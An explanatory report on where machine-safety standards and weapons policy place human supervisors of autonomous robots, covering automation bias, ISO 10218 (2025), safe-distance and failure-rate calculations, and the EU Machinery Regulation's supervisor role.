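# Human oversight of AI-driven robots: where safety standards place the human and how far operators over-rely on the machine

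## What it means to have a human in the loop or on the loop

Human oversight of a robot is any arrangement in which a person approves, watches, guides or reviews what the machine does. Examples include a technician beside a welding arm, a control-room worker watching twenty driverless trucks on a screen, and a remote helper who tells a stalled robotaxi which lane to take. Companies and regulators often cite such a person as the reason a machine is safe, usually with the phrase "human in the loop" or "human on the loop". These phrases describe only where the person stands in the sequence of events. Safety depends mostly on how much the person can see, how long they have to act and how well they do the job.

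A driverless forklift in a warehouse is about to carry a pallet from a loading bay to a shelf. With a human in the loop, the forklift waits until a worker approves the move. With a human on the loop, it sets off by itself while a worker, who can stop it, watches or waits for an alert. With the human out of the loop, it sets off by itself and nobody is in a position to step in, although people wrote its rules beforehand and may read its log afterward.

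Within a minute, a worker can be in the loop when approving a forklift's job, on the loop while watching it drive, and out of the loop for the small steering corrections that its software makes many times a second. So "in the loop" means little unless it is clear which action the person controls.

### Where the terms come from

The loop is an engineering control loop, which measures something, compares it with a goal, acts, and measures again. Someone driving an ordinary forklift is part of that loop. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, studied what is left for people to do once a computer takes over the measuring and correcting. One early problem was how to control a robot arm on the Moon from Earth. A radio signal takes more than two and a half seconds to get there and back, so an operator steering the arm by hand must move it a little, wait, and look. In 1967 William Ferrell and Sheridan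 proposed that the operator give the distant machine a short goal and let it run the loop locally. They called this supervisory control.

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-step scale of automation that engineers still use. At the fifth step, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At the sixth, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. The two look alike on a screen, but if the person doesn't respond, the machine acts only at the sixth step. A veto window therefore puts a human on the loop, even if a company markets the system as "in the loop".

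The wider public met these phrases through weapons. In November 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which sorted armed robots into human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop weapons. Two days later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The glossary in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised text of that directive, has no "loop" in it. It divides weapons by who selects the target:

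- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

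According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security in July 2026, the Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous" corresponds roughly to "in the loop", and "operator-supervised" comes closest to "on the loop". The comparison is useful, with some caveats. The Pentagon still classes a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous. A human in the loop may also have made the decision well before the weapon strikes, since "fire and forget" homing missiles count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen target. In a harder case from the article, a brigade launches a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The definitions don't make clear whether the original choice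 of target still covers each lone tank.

The category depends on how an army uses a weapon as well as on what the weapon can do. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that a potentially autonomous weapon is reportedly being used as a semi-autonomous one. A change in procedure could reverse that without any change to the hardware.

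All these weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon deliberately leaves this standard undefined, arguing that the right level varies with the setting. New autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The department exempts some operator-supervised systems from these approvals. They include systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against missiles and other incoming materiel in "time-critical or saturation attacks", when a supervisor has the least time to overrule the weapon.

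In 2012 the Department of Defense wrote "human-supervised" where it now writes "operator-supervised", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the main definition had also dropped "human" before "operator". The change seems to matter little, since the glossary defines an operator as a person. The terms may change again. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that month, worried that a rapid revision might shorten testing or weaken operators' ability to exercise judgment. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December 2026.

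### Four jobs under one name

"Human oversight" can mean at least four jobs, and they ask for different abilities. For the forklift they look like this:

| Job | What the person must perceive | What the person must decide | What the person must do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | The load, the destination and the planned route, usually from a summary on a screen | Whether this move should happen | Allow or refuse it | As long as the forklift can stand idle |
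| Watching and intervening | The one move that is going wrong among many that go right | Whether to interrupt | Stop the forklift or take over | Often a few seconds |
| Answering the machine's questions | The scene, through the forklift's cameras and its message | Whether, say, the object in the aisle is a plastic sheet or a fallen box | Pick an answer or suggest a path, while the forklift keeps control of its motion | Seconds to minutes, while the forklift waits |
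| Reviewing afterwards | Logs, damage, near misses and patterns over many moves | Whether the machine or its rules need to change | Change the settings, report the fault or withdraw the machine | Hours to weeks |

The approver has the easiest position in theory, because the robot waits for their decision. But waiting holds up the work, so the approver is under pressure to decide quickly. A worker with three hundred approvals in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each, and much less if they have other work to do. At the extreme, approval becomes a formality, even though a human is still in the loop. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite evidence that Israeli analysts in the Gaza war often approved targets from an AI system called Lavender with minimal scrutiny, sometimes within a few seconds.

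How long a supervisor on the loop has to intervene depends on the hazard. A forklift moving at 1.5 metres per second reaches a person five metres away in a little over three seconds. In that time the supervisor has to look at the right screen, understand the picture and press stop, and the forklift has to brake. The Pentagon's definition of operator supervision is stricter on timing than everyday usage. It requires that the operator can end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, so a stop button that a person can reach only after the collision would not qualify.

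When the machine sends a request for input, it at least directs the operator's attention to the right place. The Pentagon similarly requires a weapon system that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area to break it off or get further input from an operator. But this arrangement only helps when the software registers doubt, so it doesn't protect against confident mistakes. If the forklift's software confidently classifies a crouching worker as a cardboard box, it sends no request.

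A reviewer has time to think and can compare thousands of moves, which makes rare faults easier to see, but review comes too late to help someone a forklift has already hit.

### Trusting the machine too much

Researchers who study how people oversee machines use the terms overtrust and overreliance, though not all in the same way. Overtrust is a mistaken belief about what a machine can do, such as a supervisor's belief that a forklift can detect people in dark clothing when it can't. Overreliance means acting on a machine's output, or failing to check it, when a check would have shown the output to be wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts a model's code with a security hole, despite having the expertise to do otherwise.

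Too much trust in a machine often leads to overreliance, but people also rely on machines to save time or reduce their workload, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. A worker may think poorly of the forklift and still approve every move without reading it because lorries are queuing outside. A survey that finds operators sceptical is therefore weak evidence that they check the machine's decisions. People can also rely on a machine too little. In a 1997 paper that much of this research builds on, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse", as when a worker tired of false alarms switches off a detector that was right most of the time.

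Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice. For example, a pilot shuts down the healthy engine because an automated checklist identified it as the faulty one, although the cockpit instruments pointed to the other. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a pilot using autopilot fails to correct a slow drift in altitude that the altimeter shows plainly.

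Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually while busy with something else. A supervisor who does paperwork through the night shift because the forklifts have run well for months is complacent even if nothing goes wrong that night. Complacency may lead to an omission error, such as failing to notice that a forklift is drifting.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, which is close to complacency, the person never looks at the contrary evidence. In the strong form, the person sees the evidence but follows the machine anyway. Their military example is from the 2003 Iraq War, when US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot operators followed the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays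 were wrong. A rule requiring people to look at the raw data might help with the weak form, but it would have done little for the Patriot crews, who had already seen contrary evidence.

The cause of automation bias is disputed. People may use the machine's cue as a shortcut because checking takes effort, or they may credit the machine with better judgment than their own. Experiments in simulated cockpits and control rooms give some support to both explanations. Jovchevski and colleagues apply the term only where contrary evidence was within reach and the person had a fair chance to use it, a limit that is easy to overlook in an accident inquiry. To the extent that the analysts who approved Lavender's targets had no time to verify them, they therefore class the approvals as wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. The distinction affects the remedy, since better training might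 correct a bias, but a job that allows five seconds per decision needs to be redesigned.

### The order of measures in machine safety

Machine-safety engineers trust human attention less. Under ISO 12100, the international standard for the safe design of machinery, a designer must reduce risk in a fixed order. The first step is safe design, such as a lighter forklift, a lower top speed or a route that never crosses a footpath. The second is to reduce the remaining risk with guards and protective devices, such as a fence or a laser scanner that stops the forklift when somebody comes near. The designer may use information, such as warning signs, manuals and instructions on what training the workers need, only for the risk that is still left. A designer who could fit the scanner may not put up a sign instead. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, builds on the same order.

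In this scheme, the emergency stop button only supplements the other protective devices, because it works only if a person notices the danger and reaches the button. A human on the loop has just a view of the machine and a way to stop it, and machine-safety engineers add these after they have made the machine safe by other means.

The scanner's stop is a safety function, a function of a machine whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Engineers can test such a function and limit how often it may fail dangerously per hour of operation, which is much harder to do for a supervisor's attention late in a night shift. When the function triggers or something in the machine breaks, the machine should go into a safe state, which is often but not always a standstill. A forklift with a pallet raised overhead has to keep holding it, so cutting all power could be dangerous, and a driverless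 car that stops on a railway crossing is not safe either.

Some robots now act on the output of a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. In some designs, the model turns an instruction such as "clear bay four" into steps that other software carries out. In others, a related model converts the instruction and camera images directly into movements. In either design, the robot acts on a mistake in the model's output unless other software, a protective device or a person stops it.

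The forklift's scanner will stop it for a person in the aisle, whichever software chose the route. The scanner will not react if the plan puts a pallet of solvent beside a heater, because nobody is in the way. An engineer who anticipates that mistake can write a rule against it. Whoever approves the plan or watches the forklift carry it out has to catch the mistakes that nobody anticipated.

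## Industrial robots: the ISO 10218 standard of 2025

A welding robot in a car plant usually works behind a fence. Opening the gate triggers a switch that stops the arm, even if nobody is watching. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, relies on this kind of protection. It treats the people around a robot mainly as people to protect. It gives them several controls, but it rarely makes one worker's safety depend on another's alertness.

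The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself, meaning the arm and its controller. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished installation, including the tool on the arm, the workpieces, the program and the surrounding fence or sensors. Part 2 requires safeguards for operators at every stage from installation to repair. Clause titles in both parts use the word "monitoring" for tasks that equipment does, such as checking the arm's speed or its distance from a person, and none of them mentions a human supervisor.

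The standard is voluntary, but following it has legal effect in Europe. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts as harmonised standards on September 7, 2026. Authorities therefore presume that a manufacturer who follows them meets the legal requirements they cover. The listing applies under the Machinery Directive and ends on January 20, 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces that directive. In the United States, the standards institute ANSI has issued the new text as part of R15.06-2025, the national standard for industrial robots.

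The standard applies only where employers keep the public out and the people near the robot are working adults. ISO excludes:

- underwater, police, military, airborne and space robots
- medical and healthcare robots, and prosthetics
- service robots that the public can approach, and consumer products
- machines that lift or transport people
- multi-purpose lifting machines such as cranes and forklift trucks

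The standard also does not cover the hazards of driving when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile base. The driverless forklift in the previous section is therefore outside ISO 10218, as are robotaxis and household robots.

### What changed in 2025

The 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, while the new Part 1 requires more than 20, according to *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025). Roberta Nelson Shea, who works for the robot maker Universal Robots, has chaired the committee behind the standard. She says the main change is that the requirements are now explicit, since careful readers could already infer many of them from the old text. The old edition also set one reliability level for all safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by another committee member. The new edition lists the functions individually and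 gives each a default level, which a designer may change after a fuller risk assessment.

Part 1 of the revised standard now also requires designers to account for reasonably foreseeable misuse (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*). For example, if workers will predictably reach past a guard to free a jammed part, the designer has to plan for it.

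The 2025 standard replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". Companies use the older term, or "cobot", for light arms that work beside people without a fence. ISO changed the term because a robot that is harmless with one tool may be dangerous with another. A slow, weak arm might be safe to stand next to when it hands over cardboard boxes, but not when it holds a knife. ISO therefore states that engineers can develop and validate only the application as collaborative.

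Most of the rules for such applications come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that set limits on speed, distance, force and pressure where people and robots share a space. ISO has moved its content into ISO 10218. The method for calculating a safe distance is in a mandatory annex of Part 2, while the limits on contact with the body are in an informative, non-mandatory annex.

### Where a person acts

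A person must choose the operating mode, hold an enabling device when working near a live robot, restart the robot after a stop, and press the emergency stop if something goes wrong. Much of this happens outside normal production. Studies in Sweden and Japan found that many robot accidents occur during programming, testing, setup and maintenance, according to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA that draws on the 2012 American edition of the standard.

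Industrial robots have an automatic mode for production and manual modes for tasks such as programming. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes a mode selector that a worker can lock in each position, for instance with a removable key, or an equivalent such as an access code. A technician who takes the key into the cell can be fairly sure that no colleague will switch the robot back to automatic.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), adds conditions for running a machine with a guard open. Selecting this mode must disable all other modes, allow hazardous movement only under reduced risk and while someone keeps hold of a control, and prevent anyone from setting off a movement by touching a sensor. If the machine cannot meet all these conditions, the mode selector must activate other protective measures.

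**Holding the enabling device.** A technician who programs a robot from inside the fence carries a handheld control with a three-position switch. The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops it, because a frightened person may do either. The device works even if the technician faints or panics, so holding it is much less demanding than watching the robot and judging when to stop it. OSHA lists the lack of an enabling device as a possible cause of an accident in which a robot moved unexpectedly during programming and struck a worker.

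In the usual manual mode, the robot may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second, so it needs at least two seconds to cover half a metre. OSHA describes this as slow enough for a person to avoid hazardous contact. The rules do rely on the technician's reactions here, but the technician is protecting themselves, stands close to the arm with a stop in hand, and has a safety function to hold the speed down. Over-familiarity is still a weakness, and OSHA names it as the most common problem. Workers put themselves in dangerous positions while programming or repairing a robot they know well.

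The Machinery Regulation generally requires a deliberate action on a control to restart a machine after a stop. The operator must be able to make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts, and people must have time to leave the danger zone or prevent the start.

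The first option is the clearest case in which one worker's attention protects another. But the check is short, and the worker makes it while the machine stands still, which is closer to approving an action than to keeping watch.

A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. In a shared workspace, the robot often resumes once its sensors confirm that everyone has left. Designers can misjudge when a restart is safe. In one OSHA example, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor without taking the robot out of automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled that the way was clear, and the robot resumed its path and hit the worker.

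The emergency stop button must always work, whatever the mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III of the Machinery Regulation also makes it a legal requirement that emergency stops be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". The outgoing directive has the same rule.

Other clauses of the annex limit what a designer may expect of people. Foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations, and designers must limit the need for operators to intervene. The ergonomic principles include "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", yet many on-the-loop jobs require this kind of monitoring. The regulation does create a supervisor role for autonomous mobile machines, the subject of the next section.

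### Sharing a space with a robot

Two methods let people and moving robots share a space without a fence. Speed and separation monitoring keeps them apart, while power and force limiting allows them to touch.

With speed and separation monitoring, a sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before that person can reach it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while both are empty, slows steadily as a person approaches through the warning field, and stops when they enter the protective field. If the protective field extends one metre from the robot and the warning field extends three, the robot runs at half speed when a person is two metres away.

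Fixed fields can cause needless stops because they have to allow for the robot's fastest movement. The cell in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) recalculates the safe distance around each part of the arm every tenth of a second. This distance grows when the arm moves fast and shrinks when it slows down. Safety interventions made production take 11% longer, a smaller delay than under a more conventional scheme.

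Power and force limiting assumes that the robot will sometimes touch someone. Part 2 distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot pushes a body part that can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps the body part against something. Engineers measure the total force and the pressure, because a sharp edge can injure someone with little force.

The limit on force determines a limit on speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains the method, which treats the body part as a spring and limits the energy the robot may transfer to it. ISO/TS 15066 modelled the chest as a 40-kilogram mass behind a spring with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, and allowed a brief impact of 280 newtons. Compressing the spring to that limit takes about 1.6 joules. If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass of 10 kilograms,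 it transfers this much energy at about 0.63 metres per second, so it must move more slowly than that wherever it could hit someone's chest.

Neither method depends on a bystander noticing anything. Workers can still undermine them, for example by fitting a sharper tool without repeating the measurements. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency, warns that too much trust in a collaborative robot can reduce vigilance and make accidents more likely.

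### How far away is safe

The safe distance has to cover everything that can happen between the moment a person comes too close and the moment the robot stands still. In simplified form:

```
S = vh × (tr + ts) + vr × tr + b + C
```

Here vh is the person's speed, tr the time the system takes to react, ts the time the robot takes to stop, vr the robot's speed towards the person, and b the robot's braking distance. C is a margin for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it. The person keeps walking until the robot stops. As in the model in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the robot keeps its speed during the reaction time and then brakes at a constant rate.

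Suppose a robot moves towards a person at 1 metre per second while the person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the usual design value for walking speed. The sensor and controller react in 0.1 seconds, the robot stops in another 0.3 seconds, and the margin is 0.2 metres.

- The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it brakes, and 0.15 metres while braking.
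- With the margin, the safe distance is 1.09 metres.

Drivers' reaction times are a rough guide to how long a colleague watching the cell would take to press a stop button in place of the sensor. In a 2000 review of braking studies, the psychologist Marc Green concluded that drivers need about 0.7 seconds when they know a signal is coming and about 1.5 seconds when something surprises them. The last row of the table assumes a supervisor who is looking at another screen and needs five seconds to notice, understand and act.

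| Who or what triggers the stop | Reaction time | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and controller | 0.1 s | 1.09 m |
| Person expecting to press the button | 0.7 s | 2.65 m |
| Attentive person taken by surprise | 1.5 s | 4.73 m |
| Supervisor looking elsewhere | 5 s | 13.83 m |

Each extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 metres to the clearance needed, because the person and the robot are both still moving. If the watcher were surprised, the robot would need almost five metres of clear floor on every side, which would defeat the purpose of sharing a workspace.

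If the surprised watcher has to stop the robot, no robot speed is safe when a person is two metres away, because the person walks 2.4 metres before the watcher has pressed the button. With the sensor, this robot could approach the person from that distance at up to 1.9 metres per second and still stop in time.

### How often devices and people fail

A sensor can fail too, so the standard limits how often. It expresses the limit as a performance level from a to e, defined in ISO 13849-1. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is a fault that would keep the safety function from working. It injures someone only if they need the function before anyone finds the fault.

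| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit, running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 years |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 38 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 years |

IBF Solutions reports that level d is the default requirement for the enabling device, the reduced-speed function and the protective stop that a scanner or gate triggers. The emergency stop needs only level c, which fits its role as a backup. Part 1 also has a new class for very weak robots, which usually need only level b. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), by the robot-control company KEBA, describes an alternative to level d in the draft. A manufacturer could show fewer than 4.43 dangerous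 failures per 10 million hours, or one in about 2.3 million hours.

Published human error rates measure failures per attempt, not per hour. HEART, a method the British engineer Jeremy Williams introduced in 1986, gives a typical rate of 1 in 50 for a quick, routine task that needs little skill, and 1 in 2,500 for a completely familiar, well-designed task done by a highly trained and motivated person.

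To compare these rates with performance levels, suppose someone steps too close to a robot once every eight-hour shift, and a colleague has to stop the robot. At the typical rate, the colleague fails about 2.5 times per thousand hours, which is 2,500 times the upper limit for level d. Even the better rate is 50 times that limit and meets only level a. To match level d, the colleague could miss at most one intrusion in 125,000 shifts.

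This is only an order-of-magnitude comparison. HEART draws on a mixture of tasks, few of which resemble watching a robot, and its rates depend heavily on conditions. Performance levels also leave out some ways a safeguard can fail to protect people, such as when a scanner works properly but an engineer has set its field too small. But the gap is so large that better training for the person watching the robot probably wouldn't close it.

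Engineers in chemical plants and refineries often rely on people as a safeguard, but they assume that people reduce the risk only modestly. In layer of protection analysis, a common way of adding up safeguards, they typically assume that an operator responding to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten, which limits the risk reduction to a factor of ten. Even this reduction usually requires a clear alarm, a written procedure, training, and enough time to respond, often ten minutes or more. Someone watching a robot has only a second or two to react when a person walks up to it.

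The standard model in Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator gives control-room staff no chance of diagnosing an abnormal event within the first minute, and a one-in-ten chance of failing if they have ten minutes. Diagnosing a reactor fault is much harder than seeing that someone is too close to a robot. But a supervisor who has to work out whether a robot's odd movement is a fault or part of its plan faces a problem more like the reactor operator's.

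### Robots that have to balance

All these calculations assume that the robot can stop safely. The simplest way to stop most machines is to cut the power, called a category 0 stop. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under power and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop brings it to rest and leaves the power on. Brakes can hold a factory arm in position without power, but a walking humanoid falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

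Established machine-safety methods rely on a machine becoming harmless when it loses power, but a balancing humanoid becomes dangerous. Its safe state is therefore to stand still and keep balancing, which requires power, working motors and working software. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. A humanoid is hardest to stop in mid-step, when only one foot is on the ground.

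Researchers from Siemens built a work cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid to test how far the established methods could go. The robot picks up and puts down small cubes in a space of about 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor encloses most of the space, and a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone passing through, covers the open side. When something breaks a beam, a safety controller sends a wireless stop command, and software on the robot commands it to halt and stay upright. The robot does the same if it loses the connection. After any stop, someone must clear the cause and confirm a reset before the robot moves again.

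Engineers can calculate failure rates for the light curtain and the safety controller. In a Siemens reference system for ordinary machines, the detection and decision steps together fail dangerously about six times in a billion hours. The last step, in which a pair of switches cuts the power, also has a known failure rate. Ding and colleagues could not give a failure rate for the humanoid's last step, because it depends on balancing software that runs on a computer without a safety rating. Their cell can reliably send the stop command, but nobody can yet certify how reliably the robot will stop without falling.

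The humanoid also has an obstacle detector that can stop it, but the researchers did not count it in their safety case because nobody had established its reliability. Others have trained a neural network to predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely and to intervene while a safe stop is possible. That might prevent falls, but the network gives only a probability that the stop will succeed, not a guarantee that could be certified.

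An emergency-stop button has the same problem. If it cuts the power, the robot may fall, and the Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to work "without creating additional risks". If it instead commands the robot to stand still, it relies on the same balancing software as the light curtain. Ding and colleagues use the second design and treat the button as a supplement to the light curtain and the layout of the cell.

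ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance, whether on legs or wheels. In August 2026 Ding and colleagues wrote that no dedicated standard for industrial humanoids existed yet, and ISO does not appear to have published 25785-1 by early December. For now, the most dependable protection is to keep people out of reach of the robot's arms and out of the area where it could fall.

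## Driverless machines in yards, mines and fields: the supervisor in the EU Machinery Regulation

Keeping people away from a robot is harder when the robot drives around. A factory can fence in a welding arm, but few farmers could fence every field, and people have to walk through freight yards and mines to do their jobs. From January 20, 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will apply to driverless machines in such places. It calls the person on the loop the supervisor, gives that person very few powers, and requires the machine to protect people without the supervisor's help.

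The outgoing Machinery Directive assumes that every moving machine has a driver, who rides on it, walks beside it or steers it by remote control. The new regulation keeps that role and adds autonomous mobile machinery, which it defines in section 3.1.1 of Annex III. Such a machine has an autonomous mode in which all its essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator" throughout the area where it travels and works. A driverless truck that is safe only while someone watches it would not meet this definition.

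### What the supervisor may do

The supervisor uses the "supervisory function", a device that delivers information or alerts and sends a limited set of orders. The regulation calls this "remote non permanent surveillance", so the supervisor does not have to watch constantly.

Section 3.2.4 allows the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor cannot steer a dump truck around a rock or correct it when it misclassifies a plastic bag as a rock. Remote assistance, in which a person responds to queries from the machine, therefore seems to fall outside the supervisory function.

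The supervisor must receive a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and position. They must also receive alerts about unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or imminent, that require them to step in. The device may accept orders only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, in person or on a screen, and while the protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

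This last rule requires an active device but doesn't require anyone to look at it, so a farmer with the app running on a phone in a jacket pocket would probably comply.

Read literally, the condition on orders blocks a remote stop when a camera or laser scanner has failed, which is when the supervisor might most want one. Other clauses cover much of this gap by requiring the machine to stop when a protective device fails. But the supervisor then can't move the machine remotely either, so if a truck with a broken scanner has stopped on a railway crossing, someone has to go out to it.

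The regulation also leaves unclear which machines need a supervisor. Section 3.2.4 begins with "where relevant", and CEMA, the association of European farm-machinery makers, describes the supervisor as a "possibility". The EU's official guide to the regulation could clarify this, though it will not be binding. In April 2026 the group drafting the guide had not yet started on autonomous mobile machinery, according to the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026). On November 11, ten weeks before the regulation applies, IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported that this part was still unfinished.

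### When a driverless tractor meets a person

Under section 3.3.3, an autonomous machine must work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. It needs both if the risk assessment shows that both are necessary. Section 3.3 requires the control system to perform the safety functions "by itself", even when a supervisor gives orders. The supervisor can therefore order an additional stop but cannot override one that protects somebody.

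Suppose a driverless tractor pulls a weeder across an unfenced field. Its top speed is 5 km/h, or about 1.4 metres per second, because EU law separately regulates tractors that can reach 6 km/h. A walker is crouching in the crop seven metres ahead. The tractor takes half a second to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared.

| Moment | Who or what must act | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
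| Before the sale | Manufacturer | Assess the risks, fit the detector, and describe the intended working area and danger zones in the instructions |
| Start of work | Supervisor | Check the view of the tractor and the field, then order the start |
| 0 seconds: the walker crouches | Detector | Register an obstacle |
| 0.5 seconds | Control system | Apply the brakes |
| 1.9 seconds | Nobody | The tractor stands still, 5.3 metres from the walker |
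| The next few minutes | Supervisory device, then supervisor | Send an alert if someone needs to step in; look at the scene and decide what to do |
| The walker has left | Control system or supervisor | Restart automatically if this creates no hazard, or else on the supervisor's order |

The supervisor has no task during the two seconds that decide whether the walker gets hurt. If stopping the tractor depended instead on a supervisor who took five seconds to react, the tractor would reach the walker just as the supervisor pressed stop, and it would travel another metre before coming to rest.

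The regulation also covers several ways in which this encounter could go wrong:

- If the detector breaks, the tractor must stop.
- If the tractor loses its connection to the supervisor, the supervisory function is no longer active, so the tractor must stop working. The lost connection must not create a hazard.
- If the supervisor orders a start while the walker is still in the crop, the control system must keep the tractor where it is.

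These rules don't help if the detector is in working order but classifies the walker as a clump of weeds. The tractor drives on without alerting anyone, like the forklift that misclassified a crouching worker as a cardboard box. The walker's safety depends on how well the manufacturer tested the detector on crouching people in tall crops.

### Alerts instead of constant watching

Requiring a supervisor to watch a tractor for ten hours would create the kind of monitoring task that designers are supposed to avoid under the regulation's ergonomic principles. Alerts remove the need for constant watching, but the supervisor then depends on the software to signal when to look.

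Alerting the supervisor mostly works for dangers that the machine recognises, because the machine can stop first and send the alert afterwards. If the supervisor takes ten minutes to respond, the farmer loses ten minutes of work. But the alerts must also cover "unforeseen" situations, which the software may not recognise.

Alerts can still flag some unexpected problems indirectly. The tractor may detect that its wheels are slipping, that the weeder is dragging something heavy or that two sensors are giving conflicting readings, without identifying the cause. A supervisor who then checks the camera might see that the weeder has caught some fence wire.

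A manufacturer could make the software more sensitive, but that would produce more false alerts. Suppose the software checks the scene once a second for eight hours a day and sends a false alert in one check out of a thousand. The supervisor would get about 29 false alerts a day. If a real emergency happens once in twenty working days, only one alert in 577 is real. For half the alerts to be real, the software could send only one false alert in 576,000 checks.

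In a 1995 experiment by the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. A supervisor who did the same would ignore almost every alert from the tractor. That would be inconvenient if the tractor had already stopped, but dangerous if it was still moving and needed someone to intervene.

The regulation requires warning devices to be unambiguous and easy to perceive. The operator must be able to check at any time that they work, and information must not overload the operator. But the regulation sets no limit on missed or false alerts, no response time for the supervisor, and no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. This is partly because it governs how manufacturers build machines and leaves member states free to make their own rules on protecting the people who use them.

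The ergonomic rules may not protect the supervisor, because they apply to the "operator". The annex defines a driver as an operator but a supervisor only as "a person". But it also counts anyone who operates or moves a machine as an operator, so a supervisor who starts a tractor remotely probably qualifies.

### Machines whose behaviour changes

The regulation has extra rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". An example might be a tractor that keeps adjusting how it tells weeds from crops. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way. Under section 1.2.1, the control system of such a machine must meet these conditions:

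- It must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, and somebody must keep these data for a year.
- It must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

For example, the tractor could learn to turn more tightly at the edge of the field, but not to enter the neighbour's field for more room to turn.

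The same section forbids changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether the machine or an operator makes them. If false alarms keep stopping a tractor, the farmer must not be able to lower the detector's sensitivity to a dangerous level, and the tractor's software must not learn to ignore the detector.

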